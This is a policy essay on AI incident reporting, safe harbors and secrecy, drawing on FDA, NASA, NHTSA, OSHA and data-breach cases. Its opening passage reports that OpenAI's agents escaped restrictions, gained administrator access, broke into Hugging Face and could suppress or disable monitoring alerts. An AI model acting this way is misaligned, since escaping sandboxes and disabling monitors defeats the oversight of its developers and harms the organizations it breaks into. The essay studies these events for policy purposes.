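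The state uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. It alleges that in the weeks before the breach OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that agents had gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems. OpenAI had described these warnings in its August report. Boone adds that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

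OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more incidents than it had described publicly. The California Department of Justice complains that the company otherwise answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state's account of what happened inside OpenAI must depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish. The company's statements, which Bonta calls "self-serving," supply some of the most damaging facts in the case.

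A company that publishes a frank account also cannot control how others summarize it. The state's complaint says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in the August report, OpenAI's own staff found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face. The state uses its version to argue that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

Lawyers at other developers could reasonably conclude that detailed reports help plaintiffs, or that they help the defense. According to Smalley, OpenAI defends itself by pointing to the same technical report, the independent investigation and its notices to affected organizations. Bonta also objects to what OpenAI withheld, as well as to what it did. A company that expects to be sued whether or not it publishes details might prefer to be known for publishing too much. Developers' conclusions will probably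 depend on whether OpenAI gets any credit for its disclosures in court or in a settlement.

The suit is too recent to show how it has affected later reports. The months before it offer a weak test of whether the threat of legal action stops a company from publishing. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in mid-September and the monitoring failures in October. The threat evidently did not stop it from publishing, but it was also under pressure to publish. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.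 The EU's AI Office was investigating too. Nobody outside the company knows what it would have published without the investigations, or what its lawyers removed.

A better test would look at the contents of future reports. Researchers could check whether OpenAI still gives the dates of internal warnings and the advice of its on-call staff, and whether Anthropic and Google, which this suit does not name, include as much detail as before. For incidents that reached another company, researchers could independently check the reports against the victims' logs. Even then, three companies with different incidents are a small sample, and a shorter report might only mean a simpler failure.

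### What a safe harbor could protect

Hoefer observes that the details that help engineers prevent another failure can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A safe harbor is meant to separate these uses by limiting the penalties for those who report. In September 2026 GovAI, a think tank, recommended that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports.

The safe harbor is one of seven recommendations, and several of the others would limit how far companies could use it to avoid accountability. GovAI also recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Investigators could use the preserved data to check whether a protected report was candid. A pilot could do this systematically by comparing each developer's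 reports with its logs, both before and after the protection began. None of the aviation or hospital evidence above includes such a comparison.

The main objection is that a safe harbor could give frontier developers immunity for serious failures. A company might restart a dangerous test after an escape, harm someone, file a prompt report and avoid the penalty. The aviation precedents do not support going that far, because NASA's system and the Danish law protect individual workers and exclude accidents. They are a good argument for protecting an engineer who reports a near miss, but a much weaker one for protecting a company whose agents broke into another company.

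Giving companies immunity for incidents they report would add the least information about the worst incidents, because outsiders often learn of those anyway. Protecting only a company's analysis of the causes would bring in information that outsiders cannot reconstruct, while leaving the company liable for the harm.

The Patient Safety Act does roughly this. For AI, the difficult part is deciding what officials may do after reading a protected report. A narrow rule would stop an attorney general from using the report in court but allow a subpoena for the logs it mentions. A broad rule would also exclude evidence that officials found because of the report. An AI developer may hold every relevant record, so officials might never learn what to ask for without the report. In that case, the broad rule could come close to full immunity.

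The narrow rule leaves the facts unprotected, but this achieves little unless the company must preserve records of them and hand those over. If the rule had covered OpenAI's August report, California could still have sued, but it would have needed OpenAI's internal records to prove that there were earlier warnings. California says its subpoenas produced hardly any such records. A safe harbor of this kind therefore depends on GovAI's recommendation about data.

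Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar exchange for cyber breaches. Material from the response to an incident would be confidential whether or not lawyers were involved, and in return companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) describes the proposed privilege as nonwaivable, so a company could show findings to its own engineers or its insurer without losing protection. The privilege would not cover security measures from before the incident. In the Hugging Face breach, it would keep OpenAI's later discussion of why its sandbox failed out of court, but it would not protect records of how OpenAI had built and guarded the sandbox before the breach.

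A more modest reform would let companies give breach data to law enforcement without losing privilege against anyone else. The proposal, described on the legal publisher JD Supra, cites existing protections for what banks tell their examiners. Officials would get more candid information, but the rule would not help other developers or affected organizations that need the same facts.

Lawmakers could also exclude gross negligence from protection, as Denmark did for its pilots and controllers. That would address the worst cases of the objection but make reports somewhat less candid. A company writing its report cannot be sure whether a court will regard the decision to restart a test as an ordinary misjudgment or as gross negligence, so a cautious lawyer would leave the decision out. The number of Danish reports rose despite the exclusion, but many concerned things like radio failures, where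 nobody was likely to allege gross negligence. One compromise would remove the company's protection in cases of gross negligence but keep the protection for its engineers, so that the people who knew about the decision could still describe it.

Excluding late reports is simpler, but the deadline needs a starting point. A deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, is lenient toward companies that monitor their models badly. If it runs from the event instead, companies are discouraged from searching their old logs, because they get no protection for reporting an incident they find there. Running the deadline from discovery only for companies that monitored their models adequately would avoid both problems.

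A short deadline also encourages companies to file reports with little detail, so the protection they get for a brief notice could be provisional. An agency could withdraw it if the company didn't follow up with a full account, or if it found from the logs that the company had knowingly left out a warning.

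## What has gone wrong when safety reports were kept secret

For about two decades, American surgeons looked up device failures in a public database without knowing that the regulator held millions more reports elsewhere. Critics have also blamed secrecy for failures involving a NASA survey of pilots, the defect data that carmakers send to their regulator, and crash reports for automated vehicles. These cases are good evidence of how secrecy can fail, but all four drew attention because something seemed wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often it does.

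### The FDA's hidden device reports

Medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most of their reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that the FDA had let some companies leave many reports out of the database.

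The FDA created alternative summary reporting to reduce its reviewers' workload. After scandals over underreporting led to criminal penalties, about 15 reviewers began receiving thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, found it "mind-numbing" to review so many similar reports individually. The FDA therefore let companies apply for an exemption and periodically send a spreadsheet of well-known problems, which reviewers could scan for anything new or any sudden increase. Companies still had to report deaths to MAUDE, except for some deaths among patients with older heart valves.

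The secrecy seems to have been a side effect. FDA's *MDR Data Files* explains that the spreadsheets were in a format incompatible with MAUDE. Kessler recalled that the list of exempt devices was public at first and was surprised to learn that this had changed. Outsiders who knew the reports existed could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the wait could be as long as two years.

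Hardly anyone knew about the program. Neither the device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on equipment, nor Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, had heard of it. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a surgical stapler lock up during an appendix operation, searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

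KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* gives the FDA's later count of reports about surgical staplers and staples from 2011 through 2018. Of nearly 110,000 reports, more than 56,000 were hidden. The figures for 2016 alone exaggerate how much was secret. That year MAUDE, the FDA's public database, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000, but many public reports were presumably filed under "staples." A surgeon who searched MAUDE for both words would have found many reports, but still only about half of the total.

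The gap could also mislead anyone comparing brands. Covidien, a leading stapler maker, used the exemption, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it did not. A consultant to device companies told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports. A company that reported everything publicly could therefore look more dangerous than one that used the exemption.

The FDA released the hidden data in June 2019. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents. Almost 80% concerned blood glucose meters or dental implants, and common problems with the meters included power loss or damage before first use. This partly supports the FDA's description of the reports as routine. But the data also included 176 deaths, 59 of which were ineligible under the program's own rules. Those 59 were the reports that the rules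 were most clearly meant to keep public, and companies appeared to have revised only eight of them in later summaries. The FDA replied that its standard practice was to contact the manufacturer, and that ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of all the reports.

The FDA ended the program the same month. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren announced the withdrawal of the last 13 companies' exemptions. ECRI named misuse of surgical staplers its top technology hazard and advised surgeons to have a backup plan in case one failed. In 2021 the FDA moved staplers for internal use out of its lowest-risk class, so it would review new models before they went on sale. It had proposed this change in April 2019, about seven weeks after the first news story. The FDA may have started work on the change earlier, since reporters had been asking questions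 for months, but it had been receiving the hidden stapler reports since 2001.

Secrecy does not fully explain the FDA's delay. One of its officials, S. Lori Brown, had studied the hidden reports and published an article in a surgical journal in 2004. It counted more than 5,100 stapler reports in 28 months and called the deaths already on the public record a "reason for concern." This warning did not have the effect that a news story had 15 years later. But secrecy may have restricted the FDA itself. Its 2021 order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers*, notes that the evidence the FDA relies on to reclassify a device must be publicly available. The hidden reports could not formally support tighter rules until the FDA published them.

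Researchers learned less from the release than they had hoped. KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research* reports that the files did not show what had happened to patients. A "biocompatibility" problem with a breast implant could have meant cancer or a simple replacement. In 2022, the FDA added codes for patients' injuries. Researchers can't calculate a failure rate even from complete reports, because the reports don't show how many times surgeons used a device without trouble.

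### NASA's pilot survey

The reports that pilots send to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot show how often something happens, because pilots choose whether to file them. To fill that gap, NASA surveyed a random sample of pilots by telephone about events they had experienced, such as bird strikes and engine failures. By the end of 2004, interviewers had completed about 25,000 interviews with airline pilots and 5,000 with non-airline pilots. The project cost more than $8 million, and NASA stopped collecting data without fully analyzing the answers.

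In 2007 NASA refused the Associated Press's request for the data. In a letter quoted in AviationPros' *Airline Profits Not Valued More Than Safety, NASA Says*, the agency warned that release "could materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," the companies whose pilots took part. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, soon disowned that wording, but said NASA still had to protect the pilots' confidentiality and any confidential business information.

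Congressional staff found little support for these reasons. According to the House Science and Technology Committee's *Aviation Safety* (2007), NASA's contractor had removed identifying information within 24 hours of each interview. Nobody at NASA or the contractor could tell the staff which data were commercially sensitive, and NASA had no record of the industry objecting to release. The pilots' union, however, opposed releasing the raw answers, although it wanted someone to analyze them.

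NASA released part of the data on New Year's Eve. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey* quotes excerpts in which pilots complained of colleagues asleep in the cockpit and of radio frequencies too crowded for safety. AviationPros had earlier relayed a more alarming claim from an unnamed source that runway incursions, bird strikes and near collisions in the air came up at least twice as often in the survey as in the government's other records.

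That claim may be true, but the survey could not establish it without further work. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by Congress's audit office, points out that several pilots may have witnessed the same event. Two airliners that nearly collide usually have four pilots between them, so the near miss has four chances of entering the sample. Anyone who scaled up the pilots' answers without correcting for this could count it four times. The other government systems miss events that nobody reports. Either problem could produce a twofold difference.

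GAO found the survey well designed overall, but with other faults. The sample might not represent airline pilots as a whole. The team did not decide how far back to ask pilots to remember until about a quarter of the interviews were over, so the earlier and later answers may not be comparable. Some of the difficulty came from protecting pilots' identities. GAO suggested that a future survey might let pilots link events to particular aircraft, which would make the answers more useful but the pilots easier to identify.

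Outside experts could have dealt with some of these problems while the survey was running. NASA had set up groups of aviation specialists to judge whether the data were valid, but the groups never saw the raw answers and broke up before reaching agreement.

NASA released the data too late to change much. It had already passed an online version of the survey to the pilots' union, which did not plan to run it permanently as designed. By 2009 the newest answers were more than four years old, and GAO thought them useful mainly for historical analysis. Nobody has shown that the withheld data contained evidence of a danger that killed someone. The loss was that almost nobody used an expensive source of safety information. NASA stopped the interviews three years before the 2007 refusal, so the refusal cannot have caused them to end.

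### Carmakers' early warnings

The TREAD Act of 2000 requires carmakers to regularly send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, data that might reveal a defect. Under NHTSA's confidentiality regulation, Part 512, counts of claims for deaths, injuries and property damage are public. The regulation keeps counts of warranty claims, consumer complaints to the company and dealer reports confidential, on the ground that competitors could exploit them.

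The best-known failure of this system involved an ignition switch made for General Motors. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. The transportation department inspector general's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) put the recall at 8.7 million vehicles and linked the switch to more than 110 deaths. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* reports at least 124 deaths.

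NHTSA had some of the early-warning data and complaints relevant to GM's faulty ignition switch more than a decade before the inspector general's review. By 2007 it had information that the switch had contributed to fatal crashes. Its defects office noticed that airbags in GM cars were failing to deploy but decided not to investigate.

The audit blamed the way NHTSA collected and used its data. Carmakers sorted problems into 24 broad categories, but similar problems ended up in different categories, even within the same company. A stalled engine and a failed airbag could have the same cause but be filed separately. NHTSA had no effective procedure for checking that the data were complete and accurate. Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations* reported that the defects office had eight people screening for defects, four analyzing early-warning data and 16 investigating.

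Secrecy explains little of this, because the people who missed the defect had access to the data. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, argued that reports of crashes involving the switch had accumulated in several sources available to investigators. Some of those sources were public, including drivers' complaints to NHTSA, but no outsider used them to force an earlier recall.

Secrecy probably mattered more when NHTSA decided what to do. In its *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report*, the Center for Auto Safety objects that much of the work on possible defects takes place before a formal investigation, when none of it is public. Outsiders could not challenge NHTSA's decision not to formally investigate the airbags because they did not know about it. If NHTSA had published the decision and its reasons, safety groups could at least have pointed to the crashes it had overlooked.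 NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations.

California's Office of Emergency Services could repeat this failure with AI incidents. It could receive every report on time and still miss that three developers had described the same weakness in different words. Publishing the reports would help only if someone outside the office had the time and skill to compare them.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

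Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving two kinds of technology: automated driving systems, which drive without a human's supervision, and driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. NHTSA receives the full reports and publishes a version of them. Under the terms in force since June 2025, companies may claim confidentiality for three fields, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*:

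- the version of the automation software;
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work;
- the written account of the crash.

The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported that, for most of a year, Tesla was the only company running automated driving systems to withhold every written account of its crashes. Its competitors published theirs, and Torque News' *Tesla's 18 ADS Crash Reports All Contain Same 47 Words* counted 697 reports with full explanations from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

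When crash reports omit the software version, researchers cannot tell whether an update made crashes more or less common. Without the operating conditions, they cannot tell whether a company let its system run in places the system could not handle. The written account is often the only way to learn who hit whom, and Torque News noted that without it nobody could assess Tesla's crashes involving a cyclist and a bus.

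In May 2026 Tesla released accounts of all 17 of its automated-driving crashes. Electrek found that most were not the system's fault, although some were worrying. Tesla had withheld this largely favorable information for a year, and people who assumed the worst about the crashes were mostly wrong.

Tesla was not this open about the driver-assistance systems that its customers use. In August, Electrek described a report on a fatal crash in which a Model 3 was traveling at 104 miles per hour on what Tesla classified as a street. Tesla confirmed that its system was switched on but withheld all three fields, as Electrek says it does in 99.9% of its crash reports. Readers therefore can't tell whether the system was meant to work on that road or what it did before the crash. Electrek has begun matching the redacted reports to fatal crashes in the news, one at a time.

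NHTSA can read what the public cannot, and it has used some of its powers. In September 2025, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after the agency found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the material it marked confidential in its response secret "in perpetuity," partly because vehicle identification numbers could identify people. NHTSA could black out those numbers and release the rest, so they are a weak reason to keep the whole submission secret.

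The reporting order came up for renewal in 2026. Consumer Reports supported the renewal but objected that companies could still withhold critical details.

### How secrecy did the damage

When only the regulator reads a report, nobody else can catch its mistakes. The FDA apparently left most of the 59 misfiled deaths uncorrected, and NASA's specialists never got to check the survey. A regulator with few staff is the most likely to miss mistakes and the most tempted to accept summaries. An AI agency with a handful of specialists would be in much the same position as the FDA's 15 reviewers.

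Secrecy also protected regulators from pressure to act. After 18 years of hidden reports about staplers, the FDA proposed stricter rules for them within weeks of bad publicity. In the ignition switch case, the public did not know there was a decision to dispute.

Users, meanwhile, could not protect themselves. A surgeon who expects a stapler to fail can prepare another way to stop the bleeding without waiting for the FDA to settle what went wrong. Similarly, a company that runs an AI agent on its own network could limit the agent's access if it knew that similar agents had escaped their restrictions, even before anyone had worked out the cause.

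Tesla marked its redactions, so journalists asked about them, and the company may have drawn more suspicion than its record deserved. Nothing in MAUDE showed surgeons that reports were missing, so they took the lack of reports as evidence of safety. A partly secret system can therefore be more misleading than one with no public reports at all. If some AI developers publish their incident reports while others report only to a confidential state file, the ones that publish could easily look the least safe. An agency could reduce the problem by publishing how many reports it holds from each developer, even if it kept the contents secret.

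### Whether the reports would have existed without secrecy

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that nobody would have reported to an open system, so it would have had nothing to publish. The four cases support that reply to different degrees.

| Case | Who had to report | Evidence from more open reporting | Did the data depend on secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA summaries | Device makers, by law | Public reports about staples from Covidien's parent company rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption ended | No |
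| NASA's survey | Nobody; pilots volunteered | None; no comparable survey followed | Probably on secret names; no sign that it depended on secret results |
| Early-warning data | Carmakers, by law | None for the confidential fields | Probably not, though companies might have classified problems differently |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | Companies, by law | Tesla's competitors filed public accounts under the same order | No, though the accounts might have been less frank |

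The reply is very persuasive only in the case of NASA's survey. Pilots who admitted to falling asleep needed to know that their names would stay secret. But NASA could have kept that promise and still published the overall results, and its other reporting system had been publishing de-identified accounts of near misses for years.

In the other three cases, the law required companies to report, and many incidents had witnesses outside the company, such as surgeons, drivers or the police, so these cases are a poor guide to AI incidents that only the developer can detect. They also do not contradict the Danish evidence, which concerned individuals who feared prosecution and could choose not to report.

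The table covers whether reports existed, but not how candid they were. The hidden spreadsheets in the FDA's program contained less detail than ordinary public reports, so they offer no sign that secrecy improves candor. Tesla's 17 accounts would make a better test, because the company presumably wrote them expecting only NHTSA to read them. If Tesla did not edit them before release, researchers could compare them with the accounts it writes now, which it expects the public to see. If the newer accounts were clearly less detailed for crashes of similar severity, that would be some of the first direct evidence that secrecy makes a company more candid.

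## How publication changes what companies do

Publishing a report of a company's failure could make that company or others safer in several ways. Customers might leave, investors might sell their shares, and victims might sue. Employees might demand changes or quit. Rivals could learn from the mistake, or take more care to avoid being named next. A regulator could also come under pressure to act, as the FDA apparently did over surgical staplers. Economists have measured the effects of publicity in several industries, and some of their studies suggest which of these reactions mattered.

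### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In May 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever a fine exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The releases went to local newspapers and trade magazines, and OSHA's head called the policy "regulation by shaming." In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other employers.

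A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably not much more dangerous than one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was more likely to publicize it. Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers, and counted the violations that inspectors found there over the next three years. Johnson's final estimate uses 9,761 inspections and has two steps:

1. If the original fine was just over the cutoff, a press release was 24 percentage points more likely, and inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at the neighbors.
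2. Many fines over the cutoff never led to a press release, so Johnson divides 0.40 by 0.24. Each actual press release therefore prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection, compared with an average of 2.3 without one. That is a fall of 73%.

The 73% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 0.4 violations to more than the full 2.3. Within 50 kilometers, the estimated fall is smaller, at about 30%, but it rests on 390,000 inspections and has a narrower margin of error. In the 2017 working version, Johnson also found that neighbors of workplaces just over the cutoff had about half as many inspections triggered by a death or by several workers going to hospital. Hiding accidents would also lower that count, but accidents this serious are hard to hide.

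Johnson's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The number depends heavily on how many similar workplaces are nearby, because it sums the improvement at all of them. The working version counted only those within 5 kilometers and estimated "at least 40" inspections. The 210 figure appears to cover a radius of 50 kilometers. According to slides Johnson presented in 2022, each workplace within that radius improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected it.

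Employees seem to have been an important reason for the improvement. In areas with strong unions, a press release prevented about 1.8 violations per inspection at neighboring workplaces, while in areas with weak unions it prevented almost none. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The comparison is suggestive, but areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways, which could also affect how employers respond.

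Employers might instead have learned from the news which rules OSHA was enforcing. To test this, Johnson separated the kinds of violation found at the original workplace from all other kinds. Each group fell by 0.22 violations per inspection at neighboring workplaces, which Johnson takes as evidence against learning. But the kinds found at the original workplace were less common to begin with, so the same drop was about 25% for them and about 15% for the others. That difference is well within the margin of error, but some learning remains possible.

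There is less evidence about the workplaces that OSHA named. They had fewer violations at later inspections, but this finding comes from only 468 inspections. The difference is no longer distinguishable from zero when Johnson leaves out inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents.

### Investors and customers

Publicity can change what companies do even when the facts are already public. After a disaster killed 29 miners at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety citations in those reports. The mine safety regulator had been posting the same citations on its website for a decade. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging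 to the 151 owners that the rule covered with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC.

Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Mines report their own injuries, so some of the drop in injuries could be underreporting, but inspectors issue the citations. Workers at the covered coal mines also produced less per hour, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

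The disaster might have put more pressure on the covered owners than on others, even without the new rule. Christensen and colleagues therefore checked how both groups had reacted to a 2006 mine safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. They found no difference between the groups, which makes the new rule a more convincing explanation.

The study has direct evidence that investors noticed the disclosures. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, a covered American owner must tell investors within four business days. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around these notices. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds with a stated preference for socially responsible companies. Both reactions were stronger than those to citations that appeared only on the regulator's website. Investor pressure is therefore a plausible reason the mines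 became safer, although managers may simply have disliked signing a financial report that listed dangers. An agency that put AI incident reports in a rarely visited online archive might miss much of this effect.

Customers may react less than investors. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that thieves had stolen card numbers from the home improvement chain Home Depot, which put the number of cards at 56 million. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, reasoned that angry customers could most easily switch if the main competitor, Lowe's, had a store within three miles. They compared 188 such Home Depot stores with 114 others over 20 weeks and found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost business.

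Hydari and colleagues' estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a 10% loss. Their estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. Their method would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally. They suggest that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches may be ineffective because customers don't punish the companies. That goes further than their evidence, since such laws can also work by prompting victims to protect themselves or regulators to act.

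### Notices to victims and to attorneys general

State data-breach laws require companies to notify the victims, not the public, though news of a large breach usually spreads. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could estimate their effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using identity-theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from every state between 2002 and 2009. The published version estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%, compared with 5.7% in the working version. The reduction may have come from victims freezing their credit or from companies improving their security to avoid sending notices, but the study cannot separate the two.

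The effect may not have lasted. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found that identity theft fell in the early years, but they found no effect over 2005 to 2019 as a whole, and no fall in the number or size of breaches. The breach result is hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues had warned, disclosure laws also bring more breaches into the records, which could hide a real fall. The identity-theft result doesn't have this problem, because victims file those complaints. A likelier explanation for that result is that national companies adopted the first states' rules everywhere, so later laws changed little.

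*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effects of individual provisions of these laws. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that had not. The weights were chosen so that identity-theft reports in the two matched as closely as possible before the change, and the estimated effect is the difference between them afterward.

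| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify victims | −5.6% |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% |
| Companies must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Notices have a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Companies must notify the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must disclose the theft of encrypted data if the thieves also got the key | −11.5% |
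| Companies must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | +4.9% |

The small effect of letting victims sue is these studies' closest measure of how much publication changes companies' behavior through lawsuits. Kesari notes that these plaintiffs struggle to prove damages and even standing to sue, so lawsuits might matter more where harm is easier to prove.

The figure for attorneys general may be too high. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 35% of identity fraud came from information that businesses controlled. If that share is right, a 9.6% fall in all identity theft would mean that notifying a regulator prevented more than a quarter of the cases that companies could have influenced. That is possible, but it is a large effect for one extra letter. Kesari's summary of the results gives no margins of error, and the data cover only about 20 years. If a state adopted several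 provisions together, the estimate for one could also include the effect of another. Sullivan and Maniff, using a different method in an earlier study, also found that notifying regulators helps, but their results differed from Kesari's on deadlines, encryption and low-risk breaches.

The estimates in the last two rows of the table have opposite signs, even though both provisions remove an exemption that companies had used to stay silent. People who receive many notices about harmless breaches may start to ignore all of them, which would explain the increase. If so, publishing every AI near miss could make the serious ones easier to overlook. But the estimate is too uncertain to justify hiding near misses from a regulator, whose job is to read them.

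Reports to an attorney general are also not always public. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026) found that 36 states require companies to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 put the reports in a searchable public database. Kesari's estimate combines states that publish with states that don't, so the benefit could come from officials who investigate, journalists who read the databases, or companies that fear either. The estimate is therefore better evidence for giving a regulator access than for publication.

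### Better figures without better safety

Companies can respond to published statistics by changing what gets counted. The best-known example comes from heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, which began in the early 1990s to publish death rates after bypass operations for individual surgeons and hospitals. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. After publication, surgeons operated on healthier patients on average, a sign that they were avoiding people whose deaths would hurt their record. Patients were also better matched to hospitals. On balance, though, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest.

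The published rates were adjusted for how ill each patient was, but a surgeon can see risks that a statistical adjustment misses. The study covers only the first few years, so it provides little evidence about whether better adjustments later solved the problem.

Since 2010, large American power plants have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that these plants reduced their rate of carbon dioxide emissions by 7%. But companies that also owned plants too small for the rule appear to have moved some emissions to those plants, so part of the improvement was only in the published figures.

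Companies can also leave incidents out of their reports. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) compared the falls that American nursing homes reported for Medicare's public ratings with hospital bills for the same residents. The homes had reported only 57.5% of the falls that caused major injuries. The study can't establish whether publication caused the underreporting, because it has no comparison from before the ratings. In the hospital audits described earlier, staff reported an even smaller share of the harm, although their reports went to internal systems that the public could not see. The study does show that a public rating can rest on badly incomplete reports for years, and that an independent record such as a hospital bill can reveal the gap.

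An AI developer could drop the tests most likely to go wrong, which would be like turning away sick patients. A developer that never tested how well its models could hack would have avoided the Hugging Face breach, but it would have learned nothing about the danger. A developer could also do as the power companies did and have an outside laboratory run its riskiest tests, if the rules did not count the laboratory's incidents as the developer's own. Or it could describe an escape as a software error. Each of these would improve the published record and leave the models as dangerous as before.

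### Careful companies can look worse

Even honest figures can mislead when companies differ in how thoroughly they monitor their models. Suppose one developer's models cause 20 incidents in a year and its monitoring catches 80% of them, while another's cause 40 and its monitoring catches 25%. The first developer reports 16 incidents and the second reports 10, so a reader would prefer the second even though its models caused twice as many incidents.

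OpenAI already has reason to worry about this, since the 80-odd losses of control it reported to California's attorney general became part of the state's case against it. Nobody outside the other developers knows whether those developers had fewer such incidents or only found fewer. If an agency published the number of reports it holds from each developer, readers would learn that hidden reports exist. But the numbers could mislead readers in a new way unless they also knew how each developer searches for incidents.

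Counts from outside sources have a different bias. The main public databases of AI incidents rely on volunteers to submit cases, and Wei and Heim find that most of the top contributors to one database come from civil society, not from companies. Outsiders can only submit what they hear about, so a famous developer will probably have more entries than an obscure one with the same safety record.

An auditor could correct the figures by planting harmless imitations of an incident, such as an agent that tries to reach a forbidden server, and counting how many each developer catches. In the example above, the first developer would catch about 80% of the planted cases and the second about 25%. Dividing each developer's count of real incidents by the share it catches gives the true totals, 16/0.8 = 20 and 10/0.25 = 40. The correction works only if planted incidents are as easy to catch as real ones.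 Planted incidents may be easier to catch, since auditors can only imitate failures they have already thought of.

Small numbers would still make developers hard to compare. If a developer's models cause an average of four serious incidents a year, and the incidents are independent, chance alone will produce anything from one to eight in most years. A ranking of developers by their annual totals would then mostly reflect luck, and a company could suffer or be praised for a change in its total without having changed anything it does.

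### Which results would hold for frontier AI

The workplace and mining studies are the strongest evidence that publicity improves safety. In both, inspectors find violations whether or not the company wants them found. Frontier AI has nothing like OSHA's routine inspections, and developers themselves report most published incidents. Publicizing a company's own reports gives it a reason to be safe, as publicizing an inspector's findings does, but also a reason to report less.

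The effect of publication also depends on the number of companies. OSHA's press releases achieved so much because each one reached many similar workplaces. If there were nine other frontier developers, and each improved 75% as much as an inspection would have made it, one press release would be worth about seven inspections instead of OSHA's 210. That would still be worthwhile. But OSHA had not announced its policy, so part of the effect probably came from employers discovering that violators now made the news, which AI developers already know happens in their industry.

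It is unclear whether AI employees would react like workers in strongly unionized areas. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, which gives them bargaining power without a union. But workers who read about OSHA violations were concerned for their own safety, whereas the victims of an AI incident are mostly strangers to the people who built the model.

| Result elsewhere | What it depended on | Would it hold for frontier AI? |
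|---|---|---|
| Publicity about one workplace made its neighbors safer | Inspectors, many similar workplaces, workers with bargaining power | Probably, but on a much smaller scale |
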